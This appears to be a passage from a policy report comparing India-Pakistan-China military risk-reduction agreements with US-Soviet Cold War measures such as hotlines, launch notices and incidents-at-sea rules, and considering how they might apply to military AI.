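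The agreement covers only surface-to-surface ballistic missiles. Pakistan had tested its first cruise missile less than two months before the signing, and India tested two air-defence missiles that day, according to Arms Control Today's *India, Pakistan Sign Missile Notification Pact*. A Pakistani diplomat told the magazine that both sides had reservations about going further but hoped to add more later, which they have not done.

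Even within these limits, compliance has been uneven. The Stimson Center reports that India gave no notice of a submarine-launched missile test in 2016, although the agreement covers missiles launched at sea, and that neither country notifies the other of tests of its shortest-range missiles. It also observed in 2024 that neither country had tested missiles after the crises of 2008 and 2019, whereas Pakistan had done so during the 2001–2002 standoff. That restraint ended on 3 May 2025, eleven days after the Pahalgam attack, when Pakistan tested the Abdali, a ballistic missile with a range of 450 km.

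The 2007 agreement between India and Pakistan on nuclear accidents is narrower than the Lahore promise behind it. *Reducing the Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons*, the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, requires a government to immediately report any accident involving its nuclear weapons that could spread radiation across the border or start a nuclear war. Both governments must then act in ways that the other is unlikely to misread. The negotiators dropped the Lahore words "unauthorised or unexplained" and left out accidents at civilian reactors. Neither country has reported an accident that would test the agreement.

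The table sets out the state of the main India-Pakistan measures. It includes two agreements of 1991 on military exercises and airspace.

| Measure | What it leaves out | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Military operations hotline, re-established under a 1990 agreement | A direct line between air forces, navies or nuclear commands | In use during and after the May 2025 fighting; no report that either side has closed it |
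| Pledge on nuclear sites, 1988 | Inspections; most command and missile sites | Lists exchanged in January 2026 |
| Notice of large exercises and rules on airspace, 1991 | Any mention of drones | Still in force on paper; both sides broke the airspace rules in May 2025 |
| Lahore memorandum, 1999 | Any body to carry it out | No nuclear tests since 1998; no nuclear consultations since 2012 |
| Foreign secretaries' hotline, agreed in 2004 | Any duty to call | No known use in a crisis |
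| Notice of ballistic missile tests, 2005 | Cruise and air-defence missiles | Renews automatically every five years; the notices are confidential |
| Nuclear weapons accidents, 2007 | Conventional missiles, civilian reactors | Extended to February 2022; later status unclear |

The last two agreements have different renewal rules, which could affect whether each survives a period of poor relations. The missile agreement continues unless a government objects, while the accident agreement expires after five years unless both governments agree to extend it. Dawn reported that India accepted a Pakistani proposal to extend it with a diplomatic note in 2017, just as the term was running out. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave the new term as 2017 to 2022. The Stimson Center still counted the agreement among the existing measures in May 2024.

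### The missile that India fired by accident

On 9 March 2022 an Indian air force unit launched a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. Pakistan's military said its radars picked up the missile at 6:43 p.m. over India, apparently near Sirsa. The missile turned towards Pakistan, flew about 124 km through Pakistani airspace and crashed near the town of Mian Channu at 6:50. It damaged some property but killed nobody. Pakistan's military said the missile had been unarmed, though nobody in Pakistan could have been sure of this while it was in the air.

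India did not publicly acknowledge the launch for two days. Pakistan's military spokesman described the incident to the press on 10 March, and Pakistan summoned India's senior diplomat in Islamabad. On 11 March India's defence ministry said that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had caused an accidental firing, which it called deeply regrettable.

India's foreign secretary did not use the hotline to his Pakistani counterpart, according to the Stimson Center. Bloomberg reported that India did not use the line between the military operations chiefs either, and that air force officers concentrated on shutting down the missile system to prevent another launch. It also reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile in reply but held back because its first assessment suggested that something was wrong. If so, Pakistan's restraint rested on its own judgement, without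 the telephone call that Delhi should have made.

India later changed its explanation from a "technical malfunction" to human error. In August 2022 the air force said that an inquiry had found three officers mainly responsible for departing from standard procedures, and the government dismissed them. When one officer challenged his dismissal in court, the air force replied that the crew knew the missiles' combat connectors were still plugged into a junction box but failed to stop the launcher's commander from making an unsafe move. Pakistan called the inquiry inadequate and repeated its demand for a joint investigation, which India never accepted.

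No existing agreement clearly required India to call Pakistan. The 2005 agreement covers planned tests of ballistic missiles, but this was an unplanned launch of a cruise missile. The 2007 agreement covers accidents with nuclear weapons. India's Lahore promise to report accidents that might lead to nuclear war comes closest, but India could have argued that one unarmed missile created no such risk. Stimson Center argues that a duty to announce cruise missile tests would have helped Pakistan prepare for the accident, but this seems doubtful because India had no test to announce.

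The incident led to no new agreement on cruise missiles, according to the Stimson Center's *Political incentives will determine the next India Pakistan missile agreement*. Relations were fairly calm at the time because both armies had recommitted to a ceasefire in Kashmir a year earlier. If the same missile had landed on the night of 9 May 2025, Pakistan would have had no reason to think it was an accident.

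### The hotline in May 2025

The military operations hotline connects the army officers who serve as India's and Pakistan's directors general of military operations (DGMOs). Their staffs normally speak every week, mostly about firing and other incidents on the Line of Control, so each side knows how to reach the other before a crisis begins. The foreign secretaries have no such routine. Their governments agreed on a hotline for them in 2004, but in August 2005 they were still planning to install it that September, according to Rediff's *Indo-Pak to notify before missile tests* (2005).

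India used the military channel first, after its strikes on the morning of 7 May. Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, the Indian DGMO, later said he had tried to explain India's reasons to his counterpart, who abruptly turned him down and said a severe response was inevitable. Pakistan's military spokesman also said India had made contact after the first strikes, and that Pakistan had promised to reply only after retaliating. The two accounts differ over what India wanted, but in both the message got through and did not stop the fighting.

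The call that ended it came on 10 May. India's foreign ministry gave this timetable, in Indian time:

- At 12:37 p.m. Pakistan's High Commission in New Delhi asked for a call between the DGMOs. The ministry said that Pakistan had had technical trouble connecting to the hotline.
- At 3:35 p.m., when Ghai was available, he spoke to Major General Kashif Abdullah, the Pakistani DGMO.
- At 5 p.m. both sides were to stop all military action on land, at sea and in the air.

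Within hours, each side accused the other of violations. Ghai sent another hotline message the next morning, warning that India would respond if the violations continued. The two officers spoke again on 12 May and agreed to keep holding fire and to consider reducing troops near the border.

India says this proves that the two armies settled the matter by themselves at Pakistan's request. Chauhan repeated the claim in August 2026 and added that India had made Pakistan wait, according to Hindustan Times' *'Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting'* (2026). Pakistan's military says it never asked for a ceasefire. It says India asked for one, and Pakistan agreed days later, on 10 May, after striking back, when other governments urged both sides to stop.

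US officials give a third account. President Trump announced a ceasefire "mediated by the United States", and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that he and Vice President Vance had spent two days talking to leaders in both countries. In late August 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *‘It didn’t leak from us’* (2026), Chauhan hinted that Trump had been able to announce the ceasefire first because Pakistan had passed the details to Washington. Even if it did, American pressure could still have helped persuade Pakistan to ask for the call.

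These accounts conflict less than the governments suggest. American officials may well have persuaded one or both governments to stop, after which the DGMOs agreed on the hour and the terms. The hotline could not produce a ceasefire on 7 May, when the leaders did not want one, but once they did, on 10 May, it let them arrange one in an afternoon. The three-hour gap between Pakistan's request and the conversation is still worrying, because a ballistic missile could fly between the two capitals in about seven minutes.

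As of summer 2026, the ceasefire had mostly held. In July, Indian soldiers exchanged fire for about two hours in the Rajouri sector of the Line of Control. *Firing on the India-Pakistan Line of Control* (Kunitsyna, 2026), a Russian report based on coverage by India's NDTV, says the channel called this the first major breach since May 2025, though there had been smaller exchanges. Indian sources said the soldiers were stopping militants from crossing, so it may not have been a clash between the two armies.

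### India and China: rules for a border without an agreed line

India and China manage their frontier, the Line of Actual Control, under four main agreements. Each army holds ground up to this line.

| Year | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| 1993 | Respect the line, do not use or threaten force, and keep troops to a minimum |
| 1996 | Do not open fire or set off explosives within 2 km of the line; limit large exercises; keep combat aircraft 10 km away; negotiate limits on heavy weapons |
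| 2005 | When patrols meet, stop, show restraint and return to base |
| 2013 | Do not follow the other side's patrols where views of the line differ; consider a hotline between military headquarters |

The 1996 agreement came closest to limiting missiles. It listed surface-to-surface missiles among the weapons to be limited near the border, with ceilings to be set later. The two countries never set them, because they needed an agreed line from which to measure and stopped exchanging maps after covering only the least disputed part of that line.

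In spring 2020 India and China moved large numbers of troops to their border in Ladakh. India said China had broken the agreements of 1993 and 1996 by massing forces there, while China said Indian soldiers had crossed the Line of Actual Control. Local commanders agreed on 6 June to pull back. Nine days later their soldiers fought in the Galwan valley with stones, iron rods and clubs studded with nails. Twenty Indian soldiers died, and China later acknowledged four deaths of its own.

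The ban on firing held that night, which may explain why a battle involving hundreds of soldiers did not become much worse. But it did not prevent the fight, and some soldiers brought weapons it did not cover. India then allowed its commanders to use firearms in extraordinary circumstances. In September soldiers fired warning shots, the first shots on this border in 45 years, and each government blamed the other.

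The provisions on troop numbers and respect for the line had failed before anyone died. Communication held up better, although the two countries had not opened the headquarters hotline envisaged in 2013. Local officers met within days of the clash, and senior commanders went on to hold 21 rounds of talks. The two sides separated their troops at Galwan in July 2020, on the shores of Pangong Lake in February 2021 and at two other points by September 2022. In several places they created buffer zones where neither side patrolled.

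India announced the arrangement for the last two places, Depsang and Demchok, on 21 October 2024, but the text is not public. Soldiers removed temporary camps within about ten days and resumed patrols, which the two sides coordinate to keep them from meeting. In August 2025 the governments agreed to set up an expert group on settling parts of the boundary and to open new channels between generals for the eastern and middle sectors. Direct flights resumed that autumn.

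The patrol arrangement did not settle the border dispute or lead to the withdrawal of the tens of thousands of extra troops who had arrived since 2020. *Pak pacts may fuel ‘overconfidence’* (Rana, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Chauhan said ties with China could not be hostage to the border, but still described China as a long-term challenge.

India and China have no nuclear agreement. They do not exchange lists of nuclear sites and have not agreed to notify each other of missile tests or nuclear accidents. India does issue public warnings to aircraft and ships before testing long-range missiles, and Chinese officials can read these. Saalman and Topychkanov recorded a Chinese expert's suggestion that the two countries sign a no-first-use pact, and another suggestion for unofficial talks on nuclear matters. Neither has produced an agreement, although each government already pledges no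 first use separately.

### China and Pakistan

China and Pakistan have a friendship treaty from 2005, regular joint exercises and long-standing civil nuclear cooperation. China supplied all six of Pakistan's working power reactors, which Mehmood says generate about 17 per cent of its electricity. The two governments also consult on arms control. None of this is risk reduction between rivals, since neither country plans for a nuclear attack by the other or needs a hotline to check whether one has begun.

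Military ties between China and Pakistan can make it harder to reduce risks with India. A new radar or data link that connects their armed forces more closely is one more thing that could surprise Indian planners, and China and Pakistan have no agreement with India under which they would explain it.

### Why some measures lasted

The measures that survived best require the same small act at regular intervals. The list of nuclear sites is due on a fixed date, and failing to hand it over would be news. The operations chiefs' staffs talk every week whether or not anything has happened. Neither routine requires a minister to make a concession or explain one to voters. The foreign secretaries' hotline is just as easy to use, but someone has to decide to use it, and nobody did after the BrahMos launch.

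The working channels also benefit from being run by armies. Two officers can discuss a ceasefire without implying that India accepts Pakistan's position on Kashmir, or that China accepts India's on the border. Broader promises have fared worse because they depend on political relations. The 2005 missile agreement requires a review every year, but the last official talks on nuclear measures took place in December 2012. In August 2026 New Delhi was narrowing the scope for talks with Pakistan still further, according to Outlook India's *What India’s Post Op-Sindoor Strategy Means For Pakistan* (2026).

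The best-kept measures also need little trust. If Pakistan tests a ballistic missile without notice, India's radars can detect it. If India leaves a reactor off its list, Pakistan may notice by comparing the list with its own intelligence. But if an army promised that a person would check every AI-generated warning, its neighbour could not observe whether it kept the promise.

But even routine, technical agreements can be suspended. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 divided the rivers that India and Pakistan share, and its commission of engineers kept working through several wars. India suspended the treaty the day after the Pahalgam attack, and it was still suspended in June 2026, according to *What's Driving India-Pakistan's Track-II Talks After Operation Sindoor* (Singh, 2026). India probably did so because it is upstream and can threaten Pakistan by withholding cooperation, whereas stopping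 the exchange of nuclear lists would expose both countries about equally. A measure on AI would probably be more likely to last if both sides stood to lose something by ending it.

### Gaps that matter for AI

These rules mostly don't cover drones. The 1991 airspace agreement between India and Pakistan bars combat aircraft from flying within 10 km of the border and lists the types covered, from bombers to armed helicopters. The 1996 agreement between India and China has a similar list. Neither mentions unmanned aircraft, though a surveillance drone could arguably count as a reconnaissance aircraft. In practice, both agreements depend on pilots knowing where the border is and air forces admitting that they own the aircraft.

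India and China have nevertheless handled one drone fault rather well. In December 2017, a few months after a long standoff at Doklam, an Indian drone crossed the border in Sikkim and crashed on the Chinese side. India said its operators had lost contact because of a technical problem, and that its border guards had immediately asked their Chinese counterparts to help find it. China protested the intrusion but supplied the location. The request went through local officers who already had a standard procedure. India failed to give Pakistan similar notice when an Indian supersonic missile landed there in 2022.

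Omitting cruise missiles is more dangerous. They were among the main weapons used in May 2025, and they can change course in flight, so radar operators cannot predict their targets as they can with ballistic missiles. Software that estimates a cruise missile's target would have to work without advance notice of tests, and an error might lead a commander to believe the target was a nuclear site.

The 1988 pledge against "any action" aimed at damaging a nuclear installation could cover malware that disables a reactor's cooling system, as the Stimson Center points out, although the negotiators were thinking of bombs. Mehmood would prefer an explicit ban on cyberattacks. Even the broad reading would not clearly protect the networks that carry nuclear orders, which may run far from any listed site. The agreement also has no procedure for asking who was responsible for an attack. In 2019 malware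 infected a computer on the administrative network of India's Kudankulam nuclear plant, and security researchers linked it to North Korea. If this had happened during a crisis and India had suspected Pakistan, the agreement would have given India no channel for asking about it.

None of the agreements deals directly with software faults. If an AI system wrongly identified a Pakistani aircraft as hostile and an Indian battery shot it down, the 2007 agreement would not require India to explain, because no nuclear weapon would be involved. The Lahore wording on "unexplained" incidents fits better, but only if someone decides that the incident could lead to nuclear war.

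Even a government willing to report an accidental launch might not know what caused it. India took two days to describe the BrahMos launch as a malfunction and five months to blame its officers, even though it could question the crew and inspect a cable. Engineers might take longer to find out why a machine-learning system had failed. For a first call to be useful, the government would therefore have to say only that the launch was unintended and that no other missiles were coming. It could explain the cause later.

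## What did the United States and the Soviet Union agree, and which of it would transfer?

Between 1963 and 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union made seven agreements to avoid a war that neither wanted. None limited the number of nuclear weapons, and both governments kept building more for most of that time. The agreements are therefore a closer precedent for talks on military AI than the better-known treaties that capped missiles and warheads. Several worked for decades, and one achieved almost nothing. A joint centre for missile-warning data, planned later, never opened.

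### The hotline of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington took almost twelve hours to receive and decode a long message from Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader. Both governments had proposed faster communications earlier that year, but the Soviet Union offered them only as part of a plan for general disarmament. In December the United States proposed a direct link as a separate measure, and the two governments signed an agreement in June 1963. Pakistan's interlocking restraint regime has the same drawback as the earlier Soviet plan, because it makes individual measures depend on a larger package.

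The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) set up a teleprinter line, which gave translators time and meant that neither side could misjudge the other's tone of voice. The cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio circuit through Tangier as backup. Each government wrote in its own language. It also prepared the coding tapes for its own messages and gave copies to the other's embassy, so neither had to reveal the codes it used elsewhere.

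During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, the United States used the hotline to explain why its fleet was moving in the Mediterranean. The two governments used it again during the 1973 war and modernised it three times between 1971 and 1988. Operators sent test messages every hour, so they would have noticed a fault long before a crisis. But leaders still have to decide to send a message, as India's silence after the 2022 BrahMos launch showed.

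### The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents

No single incident prompted the next agreement. In 1969 the two governments opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), and their delegations found early on that both sides worried about accidental war. Working groups drafted a separate text, which the governments signed in September 1971. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), each government must:

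- maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and improve them as it thinks necessary
- report at once any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could lead to nuclear war
- report at once if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if someone seems to be interfering with those systems or their communications, where this could lead to nuclear war
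- announce planned missile launches that will leave its territory in the other's direction
- act, in any other unexplained nuclear incident, so that the other side is less likely to misread it

The duty to report strange warnings and interference comes closest of any term in these agreements to addressing the dangers of military AI. It would cover false missile warnings from a radar program, or an intrusion into the network behind it. The 2007 accident agreement between India and Pakistan has no such clause.

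The agreement has no expiry date, but it lets each government judge for itself whether an event is serious enough to report. Officials may also prefer to keep a fault in their warning system secret, since the other side could exploit it. In November 1979 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter to complain about an American false alarm after the press had reported it. This episode suggests that the reporting duty was weak in practice.

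### Incidents at sea

Soviet and American crews harassed each other throughout the 1960s by flying low over each other's ships, bumping warships and rehearsing attacks at close range. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That May, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making close passes at the aircraft carrier Essex, and the bomber's whole crew died (Pedrozo 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*). Moscow accepted the invitation in November 1970. Naval staffs then needed only two nine-day sessions to reach an agreement, which Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes to the practical subject and the lack of political attention.

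The agreement, which the two navies' leaders signed in May 1972, sets rules for captains and pilots on and over the high seas. They must keep clear of the other side's formations and of ships that are launching aircraft. They may not simulate attacks, shine lights at the other ship's bridge or perform aerobatics over it. They may still spy on each other from a safe distance. Naval attachés, rather than diplomats, pass on complaints, and the two navies review incidents at an annual meeting. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to civilian ships. The rules still did not cover submarines shadowing each other under water.

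Pedrozo, citing an American admiral, writes that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. Incidents probably did fall, but the figures are hard to check. A book by the naval historian David Winkler, which Bogart reviews in *Incidents at Sea*, lists some 250 hostile encounters between 1945 and 1972, or about nine a year. The two counts must use very different definitions of an incident. Winkler also lists more than 300 encounters since 1972, though that total covers a longer period and includes encounters involving Chinese forces.

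The better evidence comes from crises. In October 1973 nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides in a war, and Pedrozo reports no serious incident between them. In spring 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet forces of repeatedly harassing the landing ship Harlan County. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) says the head of the navy considered postponing that year's review. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the review was the place to seek redress for violations. The Americans went to Moscow on time but declined the lavish social programme to show their displeasure.

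The agreement faced a harder test in September 1983, when the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner and its navy then obstructed American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) quotes the commander of the US Pacific Fleet as saying that the harassment stopped after the Americans invoked the agreement. The Soviet officers were conciliatory at the next review. One American delegate thought they valued the agreement because it gave their navy a relationship with the Americans that the other Soviet services lacked.

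That source of success could be an obstacle in Asia. Pedrozo opposes a similar agreement between the United States and China partly because it would treat the Chinese navy as an equal. China refuses nuclear talks with India for a similar reason. He also points out that most of the harassment of American ships off China has come from fishing boats and coast guards, which an agreement between navies would not bind. India and Pakistan would have the same problem with a militant group's drones.

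The rules also worked best on the high seas, where a captain could turn away without giving anything up. In February 1988, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea, in waters that the Soviet Union claimed but the Americans insisted they had a right to pass through. A patrol commander in Ladakh who turns away may seem to concede the ground.

### The 1973 agreement on preventing nuclear war

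Brezhnev wanted the two superpowers to promise not to use nuclear weapons against each other. President Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger thought this would undermine NATO, which relied on American nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet invasion. He spent more than a year turning the proposal into what he later called "a somewhat banal statement that our objective was peace". According to a summary by TASS, the Russian state news agency, each government promised in the June 1973 text to avoid military confrontations and to begin urgent consultations if a risk of nuclear conflict arose.

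Four months later, during the Arab-Israeli war, Brezhnev threatened to send Soviet troops to the Middle East unilaterally. The United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide, including nuclear forces, before it answered him. The two governments exchanged messages and the crisis passed, but the agreement had not made Washington consult Moscow first. The agreement created no office, meeting or form to fill in. A three-way statement on AI that promised only responsible behaviour would have the same defect.

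### Risk reduction centres and launch notices

Two US senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, proposed the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Warner had signed the incidents at sea agreement as secretary of the navy. Relations were poor in the early 1980s, and neither government had an office that handled routine nuclear messages around the clock. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to open a centre in each capital. Staff there send set forms over a dedicated link and do not negotiate. Leaders can still use the hotline. A protocol lists the first messages the centres were to carry, including the missile launch notices that the 1971 agreement already required.

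The centres' workload grew as arms control treaties added reporting duties. Under New START alone, the State Department counted more than 25,000 notifications between 2011 and early 2023, or nearly six a day. Most recorded routine events, such as the movement of a missile to a repair plant. The volume is still useful because clerks who exchange messages daily know that the link works and what an ordinary message looks like.

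In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the centres for cyber incidents too. The Obama administration reportedly used them in October 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in the US election. Russia received the message but continued to deny responsibility. India, Pakistan and China could use a similar channel to ask each other about software attacks, but it would not make the answers more trustworthy.

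At a summit in Moscow in May 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, whatever its direction. They hoped to avoid a war caused by misinterpretation, miscalculation or accident, according to the preamble, which Russian Life (2009) reprinted. Each side gives at least 24 hours' notice of the date, the launch area and the area of impact. For a launch from a submarine, it has to name only the body of water or a quarter of an ocean, so the notice does not reveal the submarine's position.

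The agreement leaves out cruise missiles, as the 2005 agreement between India and Pakistan does. Analysts count at least 13 Russian tests of the nuclear-powered cruise missile Burevestnik from 2017 to 2019, and Russia gave no notice of its tests, according to Shulha's Ukrainian-language report, *The US, Ukraine and 39 Other Countries Call for Advance Notice of Launches*.

A launch notice also has to reach the radar crews. In January 1995 Russian crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was active for several minutes. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had told the crews. Warning software would need the notice too, or it might classify an announced test as an attack.

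### The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities

The last Cold War agreement in the series extended the naval approach to armies and air forces. Pressure for new rules had grown after a Soviet sentry shot dead an American officer, Arthur Nicholson, in East Germany in 1985, and again after the Black Sea collision of 1988. *Reducing the Risk of Dangerous Military Activities*, a Stanford University publication, notes that military officers led the negotiations for the first time.

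The June 1989 agreement covers four dangers: troops or aircraft straying into the other side's territory, lasers injuring people, units obstructing each other in areas of tension, and harmful interference with the other side's command networks. Its annexes give radio frequencies and phrases that a pilot and a ground controller can use to sort out a mistake as it happens.

The clause on command networks is relevant to AI-assisted cyber operations, but it covers only interference that could hurt people or damage equipment. An intruder who quietly copied data would not break the rule, yet the victim might be unable to tell such an intruder from one preparing an attack. Little public evidence exists of how well the agreement worked, partly because the Soviet Union collapsed two years after it took effect. The naval agreement has a much longer record. *Preventing Dangerous Military Incidents in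 Peacetime*, a University of Maryland paper that compares the two agreements, calls it largely successful after four decades but finds deficiencies.

### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado wrongly showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, saw no missiles and dismissed the alarm after about six minutes. By then fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not on board.

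In June 1980 a 46-cent computer chip failed at the same headquarters, which constantly sent test messages reporting zero incoming missiles. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, and bomber crews started their engines. Officers became suspicious because the numbers kept changing and differed between command posts, and because the sensors again detected no missiles. The fault recurred three days later.

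On 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after the Soviet Union shot down the Korean airliner, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The software assigned the warning the highest level of confidence. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reasoned that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He reported a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames.

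In the two American cases, the sensors were working and the fault was in the computers behind them, so officers could catch it by checking the original data. An AI system that combines all the sensor data into a single assessment would make this harder, unless operators could still see each sensor's data separately. The Soviet case was worse because the satellite data itself was misleading, so Petrov needed a different kind of sensor and some idea of what a real attack would look like.

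His reasoning would be much less reassuring in South Asia. After the fighting of May 2025, a warning of five conventional missiles would be believable, and a strike of that size might be enough to hit a command centre. There would also be less time, because the American officers' six minutes would take up nearly all of a missile's flight time between New Delhi and Islamabad.

These three successes are weak evidence that a human in the loop will catch a machine's mistake, though they are often cited as proof. If officers misjudged one serious alarm in four, they would still have about a 42 per cent chance (0.75³) of getting three in a row right. The people involved also had reasons to doubt their machines, and automation bias could make such doubts rarer.

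### The warning centre that never opened

After the Norwegian rocket scare, American and Russian officials looked for a way to check missile alarms with each other. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in September 1998 to share missile-warning data, and in June 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed an agreement for a joint centre in Moscow. American and Russian officers would have worked in the same room, watching data from both countries' systems. If a Russian screen had shown a launch from Montana, the Russian officer could have asked an American officer there about it.

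Russian and American officers had already shown that a joint centre was possible by working together at a temporary one in Colorado around New Year 2000, when both governments feared that computers would mishandle the date change. But the permanent centre stalled over taxes and liability for damage during construction. As relations worsened, neither government cared enough to settle these questions.

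The failure is discouraging for Asia because the Americans and Russians had far more advantages. Their presidents had signed the agreement, and both countries had warning satellites and decades of experience talking to each other. Both governments feared the deadline for the temporary centre, but officials could always postpone the permanent one because it protected against a rare event.

### What made agreement easier

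Sood argues that Cold War arms control depended on conditions that Asia lacks. It involved only two countries, which had roughly equal arsenals and could each destroy the other no matter who struck first. Oceans separated them and they had no territorial dispute, so they fought through allies. In Asia the rivals are neighbours with disputed borders, and each rivalry is linked to the next.

Adding a third party complicates some measures more than others. Three governments need three two-way links instead of one, which is a minor expense. Sharing sensitive data is harder, because anything India told Pakistan might reach China. Feroz Hassan Khan (2022), in *Strategic Risk Management in Southern Asia*, describes the three countries as two unequal rivalries rather than a true triangle. That favours separate rules for each pair, perhaps with a few common to all three. Khan's proposals include both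 two-way and wider talks.

Land borders make it harder to interpret the other side's movements. Khan notes that India and China are building roads and railways in the Himalayas that let them move forces faster and farther. Each will find it harder to tell whether the other is reinforcing locally or preparing for a wider war. American and Soviet forces also faced each other on land, in Germany, where Berlin was a dangerous dispute for years. But neither superpower claimed that the other was occupying part of its territory, as India claims Pakistan and China are.

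An intercontinental missile took about half an hour to fly between the United States and the Soviet Union, which left a few minutes for checking and a few for a decision. But there could be less time, because submarines could launch from much closer, and in late 1983 the United States began to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory in about ten minutes. The two countries agreed on risk reduction centres and launch notices in the years just afterwards, so short flight times did not prevent agreement and may even have encouraged it. They did limit how much a message could help once a missile was in the air.

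The superpowers could also use satellites to count each other's silos and submarines, and from 1972 their arms treaties barred each side from interfering with the other's monitoring. Such monitoring still works to some extent without inspections. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, American intelligence judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded its limit on deployed warheads for part of 2024, although inspectors had been unable to visit Russian bases for years. China and India have satellites, and Pakistan has some and can get Chinese help, but satellite images cannot show the software in a radar.

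During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev both feared they might lose control of events, and their governments agreed to set up a hotline within eight months. India and Pakistan also had a frightening crisis in May 2025, but each government says its strikes made the other stop. Leaders who believe they managed a crisis well have little reason to ask for new safeguards, and nobody has reported a new nuclear agreement between India and Pakistan in the nineteen months since.

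### Hostility and inequality were not fatal

The American and Soviet agreements also suggest that Asian governments need not wait for better relations before reaching their own. The Moscow Times (2015) observes that the agreements of 1972 and 1989 followed especially hostile periods of the Cold War. The two countries signed the 1972 naval agreement in Moscow about two weeks after the United States mined the North Vietnamese port of Haiphong, which Soviet ships used.

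The United States and the Soviet Union also reached their first agreements while their arsenals were unequal. In 1963, when they set up the hotline, the United States had about 28,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000, a ratio of seven to one. The gaps among China, India and Pakistan are much smaller today. Rough parity did help with the treaties that limited weapons, since neither superpower wanted to lock itself into an inferior position. But the hotline shows that two very unequal powers can agree on how to reach each other in an emergency.

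China's history also weakens its objection about recognition. Chinese and American ambassadors met 136 times between 1955 and 1970, in Geneva and then Warsaw, although the United States did not recognise the government in Beijing. The meetings settled little, but nobody took them as American recognition.

For long periods, the United States and the Soviet Union kept nuclear matters separate from their other disputes. The Federation of American Scientists calls this "compartmentalized" arms control and thinks it is probably over, because Russia now refuses such talks without a broader improvement in relations. China suspended nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan. India will not hold a general dialogue with Pakistan while militants attack from Pakistani territory. Hostility is therefore a less serious obstacle than the habit of making all talks depend on the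 state of relations. India and Pakistan still exchange lists of their nuclear facilities, which shows that an exception is possible.

### What still runs after New START

New START capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Much of the treaty had stopped operating before it expired on 5 February 2026. In early 2023, Russia suspended its participation over American support for Ukraine and stopped exchanging data and notifications, and the United States responded in kind. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Russia promised to stay within the old limits as long as the United States did, but Washington gave no formal answer.

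In August 2026 Russia's foreign ministry said that Russia still sends launch notices to the United States on a reciprocal basis, according to RT, a Russian state outlet. The ministry was responding to an appeal by the United States and 40 other countries for all states, especially those with nuclear weapons, to give 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile and space launches. Sputnik's *US and 40 Other Countries Call for Advance Notice of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) lists the signatories, and China, India and Pakistan are not among them. But China has had a launch notification agreement with Russia since 2009, so it does not object to the practice in principle.

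The 1971 agreement has no end date. The American and Russian navies held their annual consultations in May 2021 after missing a year because of the pandemic, according to the U.S. Navy. In November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman said that a secure line between the two presidents existed but was not in use at the time.

The simplest measures may have lasted because they were not part of a treaty that a government could suspend in protest. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* notes that neither the hotline nor the risk reduction centres arose from a formal treaty. They also cost little and give neither side an advantage, so a government would gain almost nothing by no longer using them.

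### Which measures would transfer

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains why software is harder to control than missiles. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts from both sides can repeat. Under a 1987 treaty, for example, inspectors measured the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned type or a permitted one that looked the same. No comparable measurement can show that an AI system will behave safely. Software also changes faster. A missile that inspectors count one day will probably still be there the next, but an army could replace the program in a radar overnight.

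Most of these agreements never relied on inspection, so parts of them could still help. The naval rules banned dangerous manoeuvres that the other crew could see, whatever the captain intended. A similar rule could keep drones away from warships regardless of the software flying them. Shared warning data could also reveal a false alarm without anyone examining the software that raised it.

The table applies these points to India, Pakistan and China. It contains judgements about what each measure could do if the governments wanted it, not about whether they want it.

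| Measure | With three parties? | With flight times of a few minutes? | For software that outsiders cannot see? |
|---|---|---|---|
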